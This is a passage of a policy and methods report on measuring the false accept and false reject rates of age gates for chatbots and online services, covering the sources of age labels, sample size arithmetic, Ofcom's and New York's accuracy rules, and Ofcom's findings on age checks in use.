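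Stewart and colleagues also tried passing a speaker only if the model both answered that they were over 13 and estimated their age as at least 13. This brought the false-accept rate on audio below 3% in ten of twelve combinations of model and recordings. It worked less well for Nemotron on short clips, where the rate fell from 30% to 14% and 24% of the children passed at least once in three attempts. Children can also get past a model with a low error rate by retrying. In a test with different kinds of background noise, only 6.1% of Gemini's answers put a child over 13, but 68% of the children got at least one such answer in 27 attempts.

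All the speakers were under 13, so the study could not measure false rejects. Requiring two answers to agree probably also rejects more adults, so a provider can't tell whether the rule is worth using until someone tests it on adult voices. The study also had no teenagers, so it didn't test the hardest cases for a gate at 18.

### Where the true ages can come from

To measure both false positives and false negatives, a provider needs conversations from minors and adults whose ages it knows independently of its own software. Every practical source of ages omits some people or records some ages incorrectly.

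| Source of ages | Main bias | Privacy or consent problem | Effect on measured errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document-checked accounts | Few minors upload proof that they are minors, and some adults have no ID | People gave the document for an age check, not for research | False accepts are hard to measure, and false rejects look too high if mainly flagged users upload ID |
| Parent-linked accounts | Minors who hide their age or their account are missing | A parent may agree when the teenager does not | False accepts look too low |
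| Consenting panels | Volunteers differ from other users and can hold back conversations | Friends and relatives named in the chats never agreed | Either error can look too low or too high |
| School deployments | Most chats are about schoolwork, and most adults are teachers | Pupils may feel unable to refuse | False accepts look too low and false rejects too high |
| Self-declared age | Minors can claim to be adults | People declared their age to open an account, not for research | False rejects look too high, and false accepts usually too low |
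| Human annotators | Mature-sounding minors and young-sounding adults get wrong labels | Strangers read private conversations | Both errors look too low if annotators and software make the same mistakes |
| Synthetic dialogues | People who defy the generator's stereotypes are missing | Few problems, unless real posts serve as starting points | Both errors usually look too low |

Identity documents give the most reliable age labels, but the measured false reject rate depends on which users provide them. A test set of adults who sent ChatGPT a document to get out of the teen version would give a rate of 100%, because the software had rejected all of them. To get a useful figure, the provider would have to request documents from a random sample of all its users, including those the software accepted.

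Age labels from parent-linked accounts are probably right, but a child who let a parent link their account has little reason to pretend to be an adult. The parents' own accounts could provide adults for comparison, but they would include almost no 19-year-olds, so the false reject rate would look too low.

Panels can get proper consent but tend to be small. *YouthSafe* (2025) interviewed 11 teenagers and 4 young adults and collected 344 chatbot conversations. Parents consented, and the teenagers agreed and chose which conversations to share. *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* (2025) says the researchers recruited families through social media and required the parents to speak fluent English. The sample was enough to study the kinds of risk young people meet. But even if a gate recognised all 11 teenagers, its true false accept rate could be as high as about 24%, because the estimate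 depends on the number of teenagers, not the number of conversations.

People who donate conversations may withhold the most intimate ones, which are often where it matters most which version of the service the user gets. Researchers can narrow the sample further. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, kept 145 of 553 donated transcripts, dropping very short ones and role play unrelated to the user's real identity. That made sense for its purpose, but a test of an age gate needs role play because the teen version restricts some of it.

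Schools know their pupils' ages, but their chatbot records may not include them. *EduWild* (2026) contains 1,726 conversations with chatbots that educators made. Users opened the chatbots through anonymous links, which protected their privacy but left no ages to compare with a prediction. In 741 of the conversations, the user was the chatbot's creator. A teacher who tests her own chatbot by writing like a pupil could easily be mistaken for one. The classroom recordings in the speech study give each child's school grade but not an exact age.

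Consent to research doesn't guarantee control over the data. Stewart and colleagues sent children's recordings to an outside company to run one of the models, and found out only later that the company stored uploads by default. The company deleted the files. The organisation that distributes the classroom recordings then asked the researchers to delete all their local copies, and the researchers replaced the models' raw answers with codes. These steps protected the children but made the study harder for others to check. Lee, by contrast, had no consent for research on record, and the signed exam answers are lost. Lee is now asking the three writers for permission. If the 17-year-old refuses, the main result can no longer be reproduced from the released data.

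Human annotators can mislabel conversations that come without ages. The readers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment were wrong more than a quarter of the time on the difficult dialogues. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) instead used GPT-4o mini, keeping a post only if it contained strong clues that a teenager had written it, such as a stated age. This is a sensible way to find posts by teenagers, but if a provider built its test set the same way, nearly all the minors in it would be easy to recognise, and the false accept rate would look too low.

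Synthetic dialogues avoid most privacy problems, and each speaker's assigned age is known, but testing age inference on them may be circular. In *SocialMaze* (2025), a test of social reasoning, a language model writes comments as a person of a given age group and gender, using a prompt that suggests vocabulary associated with that age group. Another prompt then asks for the writer's age. A high score may show only that the model writing the comments and the model reading them reproduce the same stereotypes. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by including adults who resemble teenagers, but none of their dialogues comes from a real person with a verified birth date.

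### What wrong labels do to the error rates

Self-declared ages are the cheapest labels, and a provider already has them for most accounts. Suppose 10,000 account holders say they are adults, but 500 are minors, and age-inference software flags 590 of the accounts as belonging to minors.

| True status | Accounts declared adult | Flagged as minors |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 500 | 400 |
| Adult | 9,500 | 190 |
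| Total | 10,000 | 590 |

If the provider trusts the declared ages, it counts all 590 as false rejects, including 400 people the software classified correctly, and reports a rate of 5.9%. The true rate is 190 out of 9,500, or 2.0%.

A more accurate version of the software can then have a higher measured false reject rate. If it catches 450 of the 500 minors and still flags 190 adults, the rate rises from 5.9% to 6.4%, although no additional adult loses access. A provider that chooses between versions by this rate would keep the one that catches fewer minors. If it also trains the software on declared ages, it trains it to classify minors who lie about their age as adults.

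The same labels can also make the false accept rate look too low. Suppose another 1,000 users have truthfully declared that they are minors, and the software recognises 950 of them. The measured false accept rate is 5%. But the software missed 100 of the 500 minors who claimed to be adults, so it missed 150 of 1,500 minors in all, and the true rate is 10%.

A provider can correct these figures by checking the documents of a sample of users instead of everyone's. It could ask a random sample of 100 flagged users for proof of age. About 32 of them would be adults, which implies that roughly 190 of the 590 flagged users are adults. To estimate how many minors it missed, it would also have to sample the 9,410 users it accepted. Only about 1 in 94 of those users is a minor, so this second sample would have to be much larger.

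Some people in the sample will refuse. If half of the flagged adults refuse and the provider assumes that everyone who refuses is a minor, it will count only about 95 of the 190 adults and report a false reject rate of 1.0%, which is too low. If it assumes that everyone who refuses is an adult, it will count minors who refuse as adults and report a rate that is too high. The provider should report both results as a range.

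### What a sound test set would contain

None of the studies described here has real chatbot conversations from large numbers of minors and adults with independently checked ages. A test set that could reliably measure how well a gate at 18 works would need many people aged 16 to 20, who are the hardest to classify. With 400 people for each year of age, or 2,000 in this range for each language, a measured false accept rate of 10% among 17-year-olds would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points. The set should also include younger teenagers, because false accepts probably harm them more, and older adults, because they make up most of the users of many services. A provider could then weight the results by the ages of its own users.

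The testers should choose participants without knowing how the provider's software classified them, and should include some who gave a false age when they signed up. They should check birth dates against documents or official records, then delete any copies of those records. All participants should consent to the use of their conversations, and minors should also have a parent's consent. To limit copying of the conversations, the testers could run the software where the text is stored instead of sending it to each company.

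The set needs conversations originally written in several languages, because translation would lose much of the slang and spelling that Peersman and colleagues' software relied on. Fluent writing in a second language may also mislead software in ways that a test in English would not reveal. The set also needs enough adults who write about school or children, such as teachers, parents, university students and children's book writers, to measure their false reject rate separately. An average over all adults would hide how often they are wrongly rejected. Teenagers who write formally or talk about adult responsibilities need a separate false accept rate for the same reason.

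The conversations should include homework, role play, requests for emotional support, and both short exchanges and long histories. For each test, the provider should report both types of error by year of age, the number of inconclusive results and how the service handled them, and, if the service allows retries, how many people passed at least once. It should also name the exact model, software version and prompt.

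The provider should test repeatedly, because slang changes, teenagers learn which signals the software uses, and companies replace their models. Part of the test set should stay the same so the provider can rerun it after every change to the model, the prompt or the surrounding software. Another part should come from new people each year, and the provider should keep both parts out of its training data. Even one recording of a child of known age could reveal an error as large as the one that put a 7-year-old's age at 48.

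## The accuracy that regulators require

Measuring a gate's error rates on a good test set doesn't establish whether they are low enough to satisfy the law. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, lists the qualities an age check should have but doesn't specify an error rate, while New York's Attorney General set a maximum false accept rate for each age group. New York's rules cover social media feeds, and the UK duties mainly cover pornography and services where users share content, so neither applies to many chatbot age gates.

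### Ofcom's four criteria

The UK's Online Safety Act requires some services to use age checks that are "highly effective" at telling children from adults. Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024), last updated in September 2026, lists four criteria, all of which services should meet.

| Criterion | What Ofcom means by it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Technical accuracy | The method determines age correctly in laboratory tests | Software estimates 20 for most 17-year-olds |
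| Robustness | It determines age correctly in actual use | Software works on passport photos but not on dim selfies |
| Reliability | Its answers are reproducible and rest on trustworthy evidence | A language model gives two different ages for the same recording |
| Fairness | It avoids or minimises bias | A face check lets through far more girls than boys |

The criteria separate problems that a single accuracy figure would combine. For example, a face check that accepts 1% of 17-year-olds in a laboratory but 20% at home is technically accurate but not robust. Ofcom doesn't say whether 1%, 5% or 10% would be good enough.

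This scheme gives less weight to false rejects than to false accepts. Its technical accuracy criterion does count errors about adults, such as taking a 30-year-old for a child. But adults' access to legal content comes up mainly under two further principles, accessibility and interoperability, which Ofcom only asks services to consider. A company that breaks its duties risks a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. With no stated limit on either error, a cautious company has good reason to reject more adults than necessary.

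Ofcom lists seven methods that can be highly effective at checking whether a user is at least 18: credit card checks, digital identity services, email-based estimation, facial age estimation, checks by mobile networks, open banking and matching a face to a photo ID. It rules out asking users for their age, accepting debit cards (which minors can hold) and relying on terms of service that ban children.

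Ofcom lists seven methods that can be highly effective, but whether they are depends on how a website uses them. A website could use a good face check and still accept anyone whose estimated age is 16 or over, and most 17-year-olds would get through. The list isn't exhaustive. Software that predicts age from conversations, as ChatGPT's does, is neither on it nor among the methods Ofcom rules out.

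### The argument over numbers

During its consultation, Ofcom said it did not have enough evidence about the effectiveness and risks of different methods to recommend specific metrics. The Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA) strongly disagreed in its response. Ofcom kept its position in its final guidance, published in January 2025.

Ofcom gave flexibility as another reason. According to Biometric Update's *Start assessments now and consider age assurance robustness*, Ofcom's Daniel Fitter said the guidance was meant to suit any technology and leave room for innovation. He added that numerical thresholds "may play a role, along with our criteria-based approach, over time".

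The flexibility argument has some merit, because a single accuracy figure would mean different things for different methods. A credit card check could correctly identify every card and still let in a boy using his father's. The accuracy of face checks also varies with the software, the quality of the picture and demographic factors, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. But lack of evidence is a weaker reason not to set a figure for face checks than for the other methods, since NIST was already publishing false accept rates for many products.

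The AVPA argues for a numerical limit partly because of competition. Suppose one company sells a face check with a pass mark of 25, and another sells one that accepts anybody who looks 18. A website that wants as many visitors as possible will prefer the second, and both sellers can claim that their method is on Ofcom's list. Biometric Update's *AVPA says OSA launch successful but regulation deployments need refining* reports that the association complained that some sites use highly suspect products or turn down the safety settings on legitimate ones. A numerical limit would make it easier to show that those sites are breaking the rules.

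The AVPA's members sell age checks, so they would benefit from a limit that their products already meet. But a small website that can't judge face-recognition software would also find a numerical limit useful. Ofcom made a similar argument when it wrote to the government (Griffiths, 2026, *Letter from Oliver Griffiths to Ollie Ilott*). It said that clear law had helped services comply in the Act's first year, and asked for new age restrictions to be as specific as possible.

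The Age Check Certification Scheme told Ofcom that highly effective methods should classify at least 99% of people correctly. But a check that accepted everyone could reach that figure if at least 99% of the people tested were adults. The scheme also said that accuracy alone wasn't enough and asked for independent testing of other characteristics.

The AVPA's proposal is better because it sets separate requirements for minors. It follows the technical standard IEEE 2089.1 and would require a check to stop 95% of people up to two years below the age limit and 99% of people between two and four years below it. For an age limit of 18, the false accept rate could be at most 5% for 16- and 17-year-olds and 1% for 14- and 15-year-olds. A check could meet these requirements while rejecting every adult, so the proposal also needs a limit on false rejects.

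### Which UK duties reach chatbots

Part 5 of the Online Safety Act covers pornography that a service publishes itself, and it can apply to AI. Under Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* (2025), a company that offers a generative AI tool counts as the publisher of what the tool produces, even if only one user sees it. A website that offers an image generator designed for pornography therefore has to check its users' ages.

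A company with a general-purpose tool should find out whether the tool can produce pornography. If it can, the company can stay outside Part 5 by preventing the tool from doing so. Ofcom suggests blocking certain prompts, screening the output, removing pornography from the training data, and having testers try to defeat these safeguards.

Part 5 excludes text-only pornography. A chatbot can therefore write erotica without triggering the duty to check ages, but an explicit picture would trigger it. The guidance counts audio as pornographic content, so the same story might fall under Part 5 if the chatbot read it aloud. Conversations about suicide or eating disorders, which are among the main reasons for having a teen version, fall outside Part 5.

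Part 3 requires age checks on some services where users can come across content from other users. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit that description, so a company whose text chatbot is used only in private may have no duty under either part to run an age gate. A website where people publish characters for others to chat with probably does fit, though whether it needs age checks depends on the content it allows.

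Companies that fall under Part 5 must keep a written record of which age checks they use, how they use them and how they considered privacy, and must publish a summary of the checks. The guidance's list of these duties doesn't include error rates, so a company can satisfy it without telling the public how many minors or adults its check misjudges.

### Ofcom's assessment of checks at 16

The UK government plans to ban under-16s from social media. In the *June progress statement*, a 2026 letter from the technology ministry (DSIT), the minister asked Ofcom to assess how services could tell whether someone is over 16. Some in the industry hoped the assessment would include numbers, and Biometric Update's *UK tech secretary asks Ofcom to clarify what highly effective age assurance* suggested that it might produce a statistical baseline for accuracy.

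Ofcom doesn't seem to have set a limit on error rates for age checks at 16. Its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) came out on 29 October. The law firm TLT says in *Determining User Age* (2026) that Ofcom used the same criteria and principles as for checks at 18. Neither TLT nor Biometric Update's *Ofcom identifies 4 age assurance methods as highly-effective for 16 year-olds* reports such a limit.

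Ofcom found four methods that can be highly effective at 16: photo ID matching, digital identity services, banking checks and facial age estimation. Services can still use credit cards, mobile networks and email records to confirm that someone is over 18, but these methods can't show that a 16-year-old is old enough. Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom To Issue Guidance On How Age Checks At 16 Can Support* (2026) adds that Ofcom ruled out verifiable parental consent. Ofcom's evidence suggested that too many parents would help their children get around the ban, according to Biometric Update.

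Photo ID is often needed at this age to settle a doubtful result from another method, but about 150,000 people aged 16 and 17 in the UK have neither a passport nor a driving licence. TLT notes that some can get a free proof-of-age card. TechRadar's *Ofcom reveals age-check methods for UK social media ban* reports that 90% of this age group have a bank account, so a banking check could help many of those without ID.

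Accounts of the assessment differ on how services should use face checks. TechRadar says Ofcom considers them best as a secondary check. VPNLab's *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026) says Ofcom suggests a challenge age, with a second check for anyone who looks too close to 16, but it relies on another outlet's summary. Lewis Silkin describes photo ID as a likely fallback for face estimation, which fits VPNLab's version better.

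The choice of challenge age makes a large difference to who passes. Yoti's policy chief told Biometric Update that almost all UK adults would easily pass a face check with a threshold such as 17 or 17.5. That is probably true, since most adults are much older than 17. But if a program's errors followed a bell curve with an average size of 2.5 years, about what the better programs achieved on young adults in NIST's test, then with a threshold of 17.5 it would accept 26% of people aged fifteen and a half and reject 63% of people aged sixteen and a half.

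More accurate software would keep out more of the 15-year-olds but wouldn't help the 16-year-olds. If the average error were half as large, the software would accept 10% of the 15-year-olds and reject 74% of the 16-year-olds. The threshold is above the 16-year-olds' true age, so accurate estimates would put most of them below it. Many 16-year-olds without photo ID would therefore fail the face check and have to find a document anyway, although Yoti (2025) presents face estimation as a way to include people without photo ID.

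According to TLT, Ofcom concluded that current methods of inferring age from behaviour can't act as an age gate because they work only after someone has used the service for a while. They can still help to catch under-16s who got past the first check. A chatbot company that uses these methods could partly avoid the problem by giving everyone the teen version until the software has enough evidence, but many adults would then spend their first days or weeks in the wrong version.

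Ofcom could still add numerical accuracy thresholds. The government planned to publish its first regulations for the ban before the end of 2026, and Ofcom will consult on draft guidance once those regulations reach Parliament, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom publishes assessment of age assurance methods*.

### New York's limits

New York's final rules under the SAFE for Kids Act date from 28 July 2026 and take effect on 25 January 2027. They apply to personalised social media feeds, not chatbots. The table compares their limits on false accepts with the AVPA's proposal.

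| Age | New York's limit | AVPA's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 0.1% | – |
| 8–13 | 1% | – |
| 14–15 | 2% | 1% |
| 16 | 8% | 5% |
| 17 | 15% | 5% |

New York allows more errors for older minors. This makes sense if wrongly accepting a 17-year-old does less harm than wrongly accepting a 12-year-old. It also reflects what the technology can do, since a 17-year-old is much harder to tell from an adult. The limits alone don't show how much weight the Attorney General gave to each reason.

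A service can meet every limit and still let in a fair number of minors. Suppose it has 1,000 users under 18: 200 aged 8 to 13, 350 aged 14 or 15, 200 aged 16 and 250 aged 17. The rules would allow about 62 of them to pass, including 37 of the 17-year-olds. A service with mostly 13-year-olds would have to keep the overall share of minors it wrongly lets in close to 1%.

Age checks also have to detect 98% of attempts to get around them and be certified every year. The false accept limits would mean little without the detection requirement, because a child could pass by holding up a photo of her mother. But teenagers may invent a new trick soon after a certification test, and the certificate wouldn't show how well the check detects it.

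Inconclusive results may leave a gap, because New York doesn't count them towards its limits and can let an operator presume that a user is an adult when every method is inconclusive. The gap would be widest if an operator could treat an estimate close to 18 as inconclusive, because many 17-year-olds get such estimates. Rescorla and Cooper found the proposed rules unclear on whether an operator could do this. A document check would narrow the gap by giving many of these 17-year-olds a clear result.

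### The missing limit on false rejects

New York's proposal capped the share of minors who could pass an age check but not the share of adults who could fail it. The Attorney General argued that operators already want adults to pass. This is plausible, because a social network probably earns more from an adult who has a personalised feed than from one who doesn't.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute replied that offering more methods costs money. Suppose a face check wrongly rejects 50,000 adults, and adding a bank check would let 30,000 of them through. If the operator earns an extra $2 a year from each adult who gets the personalised feed, the bank check brings in $60,000 a year. If the check costs $150,000 a year, the operator will leave it out. The 30,000 adults might value their feeds at $10 each, or $300,000 in total, but the operator has no reason to count that value.

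The Attorney General's argument holds for the choice of threshold. Once an operator has chosen a face check, it can move the threshold for free, so it will probably reject no more adults than it must to meet the limits on minors. But the argument doesn't show that the operator will pay for a second method, which may be the only way for a 19-year-old who looks 16 to get through.

The institute proposed a limit on collective failure, the share of users for whom every method on offer fails. An advantage over a separate limit for each method is that a service could still use a face check that turns away many young adults, as long as nearly all of them can use another method.

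A collective limit would need to apply to young adults separately. In NIST's test, Yoti's face check with a pass mark of 25 rejected about 91% of 18-year-olds but only about 9% of all adults. In the US survey that Rescorla and Cooper cite, 15% of 18- and 19-year-olds had no valid government photo ID. If having ID is unrelated to how old someone looks, about 14% of 18-year-olds would fail both checks, compared with roughly 1% of all adults. An operator could meet an overall limit of 2% while turning away about one in seven 18-year-olds.

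The same limit could protect minors. Under New York's presumption, a 15-year-old may get the adult feed if every method is inconclusive. A limit on how often all the methods can fail, counting inconclusive results as failures, would require operators to determine more users' ages, so fewer minors would get the adult feed through the presumption.

The final rules appear to rely on disclosure instead, by requiring certification reports to document false rejects. The rules also require an appeal process. From the reports, the Attorney General may learn that an operator rejects half of its 18-year-olds. Without a maximum rate, that alone wouldn't put the operator in breach, but it would give the Attorney General evidence for setting a limit later.

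### Whether current checks can meet the limits

A face check with a pass mark of 18 can't meet New York's limit for 17-year-olds, since even the best programs would accept more than a quarter of them. The check needs a higher pass mark, called a challenge age. If errors follow the same bell curve as before, with an average error of 2.5 years, a pass mark of 21.5 would just meet all the limits.

| Age | New York's limit | Accepted with a pass mark of 21.5 |
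|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 0.1% | Almost none |
| 8–13 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 14–15 | 2% | 2.0% |
| 16 | 8% | 5.5% |
| 17 | 15% | 10% |

The limit for 14- and 15-year-olds determines the pass mark. Relaxing the limit for 17-year-olds from 15% to 20% would not lower it, because the operator would still need a pass mark of 21.5 to keep out enough of the younger teenagers. At that pass mark, the check would reject 83% of people aged 18.5 and 10% of people aged 25.5.

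Real software makes more large errors than this calculation assumes. With a pass mark of 25, fewer than 1% of 17-year-olds would pass if errors followed the bell curve, but Yoti's software accepted 6.7% of them in NIST's test. Operators may therefore need a pass mark well above 21.5. With a pass mark of 25, Yoti's software still met New York's limit for 17-year-olds and accepted only 1.0% of 14-year-olds.

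Those results come from good photos taken by officials. On webcam photos taken at the border, the same software with the same pass mark accepted 19.7% of girls aged 14 to 17, which is more than New York allows at any age. Boys passed less often than girls on the better photos, so the webcam rate for both sexes combined may have been below 19.7%. A certificate based on passport-quality photos would be weak evidence of how well the software works on teenagers using old phones in poor light.

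Voice checks with general-purpose language models would do much worse. In the study by Stewart and colleagues, three models judged the speaker to be over 18 in between 11% and 40% of usable six-second clips from children aged about 8 to 11. New York's limit at that age is 1%. With 30 seconds of speech, two of the three models made this error less than 1% of the time, so an operator would have to make sure it got enough speech.

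Chat-based age inference can't yet be compared with the limits because Zhang and colleagues gave no error rates by year of age. Their overall false accept rate of 9.6% would be acceptable in New York if all the minors were 17, but far too high if they were all 12.

### How many minors a test needs

A test needs many minors to show that a check meets a low limit on false accepts. If the check's actual false accept rate is exactly the limit, L, the chance that none of n minors passes is (1 − L)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the actual rate is below L after seeing no errors, a tester needs enough minors to bring that chance down to 5%. The third column of the table gives the number of minors needed.

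| Age | Limit | Minors needed if none passes | Minors needed to allow for some errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 0.1% | 2,995 | about 19,000 |
| 8–13 | 1% | 299 | about 1,900 |
| 14–15 | 2% | 149 | about 970 |
| 16 | 8% | 36 | about 230 |
| 17 | 15% | 19 | about 120 |

A test that allows no errors fails many good checks. Suppose a check accepts 0.5% of children aged 8 to 13, half of what New York allows. If the tester tries it on 299 children, there is a 78% chance that at least one will pass, and the test will then fall short of 95% confidence. To reach 95% confidence with one error, the tester would need about 470 children.

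The last column shows roughly how many minors a tester needs to give a check with half the permitted error rate an 80% chance of being shown to meet the limit. A large company could find 120 seventeen-year-olds quite easily. Finding 19,000 children under eight would be a much bigger project, and the company would have to collect thousands of young children's photos to show that a face check doesn't mistake them for adults. This is probably the easiest limit for a face check to meet, even though proving that it does would take the most work.

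These numbers refer to different children, not photos, because software that misjudges a child once is likely to misjudge the same child again. The children's ages also need to be spread across each age group. A tester who filled the 8–13 group with eight-year-olds would get a reassuring result that provided little evidence of the software's accuracy for 13-year-olds.

Reporting results separately for girls and boys, or by skin tone, multiplies the required sample size again. A test of 149 teenagers aged 14 and 15 with no errors would support the 2% limit for the group as a whole. If half of them were girls, it would show only that the error rate for girls was probably below about 4%.

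The requirement to detect 98% of circumvention attempts raises the same problem. If a check catches all 149 attempts in a test, the tester can be 95% confident that it catches at least 98% of similar attempts. But if every attempt used a printed photo, the test doesn't measure how well the check catches a teenager who uses a face-swapping app.

### Standards in the EU and Australia

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors are closer to Ofcom's approach than to New York's. They list criteria for judging a method (accuracy, reliability, robustness, unintrusiveness and non-discrimination) but set no maximum error rate. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s requires platforms to take "reasonable steps". According to VPNLab, the UK government presents this as a weaker standard than its own.

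*YOTI* (2025), from Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial, lists measures that companies use to guard against errors, such as setting thresholds according to risk, checking picture quality and confirming that a live person is in front of the camera. These precautions are sensible, but a check that uses all of them can still accept too many 15-year-olds.

ISO/IEC 27566-1, the international standard on age assurance, defines common terms and provides a framework for describing age checks. It leaves the acceptable error rate to the law or to whoever relies on the result. A chatbot company could therefore follow the standard and still have to decide how many minors it is willing to let through.

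## Regulators' observations of age checks in use

To find out how age checks work in practice, Ofcom required 32 online services to provide information. Its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) mainly covers the six months after UK duties to protect children from harmful content took effect on 25 July 2025. Users of these services completed over 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months.

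In December 2025, Ofcom asked 19 pornography services, nine social media services and four dating services how their age checks worked, what results they gave and what they cost. It also surveyed children, parents and adults, tracked which websites and apps 701 children aged 8 to 14 used, and bought traffic estimates from Similarweb, a web analytics company.

The sample has no category for chatbots, and Ofcom warns that the sample isn't representative even of the three industries it covers. The total of 69 million checks is probably too low, because only some services supplied figures for December. It also excludes age inference, because repeated estimates of everyone's age would far outnumber the other checks. Ofcom withheld most of the services' names, so outsiders can't compare a company's answers with its public claims.

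### How Ofcom judged age inference

Five of the nine social media services ask for an age check only when a user tries to open adult content or features. The other four ask users their age when they join, then use their own software to infer from activity and account data whether a user is a child. If the result is uncertain, the service may ask for a selfie, an identity document or another check.

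Ofcom asked each of the four companies how many users it applied its child protections to, and estimated from several other sources how many children used each service. A company that protects far fewer users than there are children on its service has probably missed many of them. Ofcom didn't run the companies' software on people of known age.

In some cases, the companies' figures were consistently lower than Ofcom's estimates. Ofcom concluded that some services may have failed to detect a significant proportion of their child users. It published neither set of figures and did not say how large the gaps were, so outsiders cannot use them to calculate a false accept rate.

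Part of the gap may come from how each side counted. Ofcom's estimates include children who browse without logging in, while the companies mostly counted accounts. A company might also count a child with two accounts twice, which would raise its figure. Two of the four companies said they block harmful content for everyone who is logged out, so children without accounts might be protected even though those companies haven't counted them.

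Even with a perfect count, the comparison would mix the two kinds of error. Suppose a service has 1,000 child users and protects 800 users, which suggests that it missed 200 children. If 600 of the protected users gave their true age when they joined and 50 are adults whom the software misjudged, then the software found only 150 of the 400 children who lied about their age and missed 250. If it had misjudged 250 adults instead of 50, the service would have protected 1,000 users and the comparison would have shown no gap.

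Ofcom's comparison can therefore reveal a serious failure, but it can't show that a service's age inference works. It also gives no false reject rate.

Ofcom's surveys of children add little evidence about age inference. In late 2025, 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing harmful content online in the previous four weeks, compared with 70% in the spring, before the duties took effect. The share who said they had come across something inappropriate that upset them fell from 29% to 24%. These figures cover services with every kind of age check. They also depend on content moderation, since a service that has a child's correct age can still show the child a violent video that its moderators missed.

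### What Ofcom asked services to do

Ofcom asked services that use age inference to replace or supplement it with a method from its list, unless they have reliable evidence that their inference method is highly effective and complies with data protection law. The request is firmer on the summary page, *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026), where Ofcom asks these services to switch "without delay" or prove with "reliable and compelling evidence" that their current method is highly effective.

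Whether a service replaces inference or supplements it could make a large difference. The four social media services already ask for a second check when their software's age estimate is uncertain, but a 14-year-old whom the software classifies as an adult with high confidence may never get one. Supplementing inference would catch him only if the service also checked some of the users its software had accepted.

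On the day it published the report, Ofcom opened an investigation into whether TikTok was meeting its duties to protect children (Ofcom, *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children*, 2026). TikTok told the BBC it was confident that it met its obligations (Biometric Update, *Ofcom launches investigation into TikTok over ‘age inference’ system*). The investigation doesn't mean that Ofcom has found a breach. Ofcom said it would give an update in October 2026.

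Asking the companies for the evidence is reasonable because they have the data and chose the method. But predicted and declared ages won't be enough, so the companies will also need independently checked ages for a sample of users.

### Whether the reasoning applies to chatbots

Ofcom objects that age inference works only after someone has used a service for a while. That matters less for a chatbot that starts every new user in the teen version. Ofcom accepts a similar arrangement on social media, where services must protect any user whose age their software hasn't yet determined, even if the user has declared that they are an adult.

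Common Sense Media's week-long test of ChatGPT showed that a chatbot has the same problem as a social network when it starts users who say they are adults in the adult version.

Ofcom's other objection is that the software may miss many children even after it has had time to work. That finding doesn't transfer directly to chatbots because they have different data. A social network has data on which videos a child watches and whom the child interacts with, whereas a chatbot has mainly what the child writes. A child who describes a school day would reveal more than viewing habits do, but one who only asks for help with spreadsheet formulas would reveal little. Ofcom also found that performance varied among social media services, so a result for one company's software is weak evidence about another's.

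Ofcom's method could work for chatbots if a company disclosed how many UK accounts it had in the teen version. A regulator could compare that number with survey estimates of how many teenagers use the chatbot. A large shortfall would suggest that many teenagers were getting the adult version. Finding no shortfall would be less informative, because a company that defaults to the teen version when unsure will also count many adults there.

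### How many adults the checks turned away

On average, 57.8% of the people who completed a check on the services Ofcom analysed were judged to be adults or above the challenge age. This average excludes the four services that rely on inference.

The false reject rate was probably between 0%, if the other 42.2% were all minors, and 42.2%, if everyone who took a check was an adult. Ofcom can't narrow this range because it doesn't know the users' true ages. It also can't tell how many of the people who failed one check went on to pass another. For example, a 20-year-old whose face looks younger than the challenge age may have then shown her passport.

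The pass rate differed a lot between methods and types of service. Ofcom attributes this partly to who takes each check and how easy the check is to complete. For example, a credit card check could have a high pass rate because few minors try it.

These figures count only completed checks, so they leave out people who gave up halfway. One pornography provider dropped digital identity checks after a week because the process was long and users were abandoning it. Ofcom gives no overall abandonment rate. In its survey of people who use online pornography, 96% of those who had chosen not to prove their age gave at least one reason related to personal data, but this doesn't show how many adults refuse.

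Appeals data could have filled part of the gap, because an adult who successfully appeals is a confirmed false reject. But only six of the 32 services told Ofcom how many appeals they had upheld, and Ofcom didn't publish those numbers. Its report therefore has no false reject rate for any service, method or age group. For a gate at 18, the most useful missing figure is the rate for 18- and 19-year-olds, whom face checks reject most often in laboratory tests.

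### Why lost traffic is not a count of false rejects

Similarweb estimates that daily visitors to about 21,000 adult websites fell by roughly a third after age checks began. Ofcom also tracked 58 pornography services. Traffic fell sharply on those that had introduced checks in July 2025 and stayed broadly stable on those that never did. Ten of the 17 services without checks gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000.

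The number of lost visitors doesn't measure how many adults the checks misjudged. Suppose a website had 1,000 daily UK visitors before it introduced a check and has 600 afterwards, all adults who passed. The 400 it lost might break down as follows.

| Reason for the loss | Visitors |
|---|---|
| Minors whom the check kept out | 60 |
| Adults who would not take the check | 180 |
| Adults who now use a VPN and drop out of the UK figures | 120 |
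| Adults who took the check and failed | 40 |

Traffic fell by 40%, but only 40 of the 640 adults who took the check failed it, a false reject rate of about 6%. Adults who leave rather than show their faces to a camera also lose access, and a provider should count that loss. But a more accurate check or a lower pass mark wouldn't necessarily bring them back.

VPNs, which can make a user seem to be in another country, probably explain part of the real decline. The estimated number of daily VPN app users in the UK rose from 1.2 million to 2.2 million. Similarweb's traffic data miss people who connected to a VPN before they started browsing. Some adults may also be watching less pornography. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child-protection charity, 47% of adults said they had cut back since the checks began.

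Traffic would be an even poorer guide to false rejects for a chatbot with separate adult and teen versions. A pornography website loses an adult whom it wrongly rejects, but an adult wrongly moved to a chatbot's teen version may keep using it. A novelist, for example, might still use it every day for tasks other than writing her novel.

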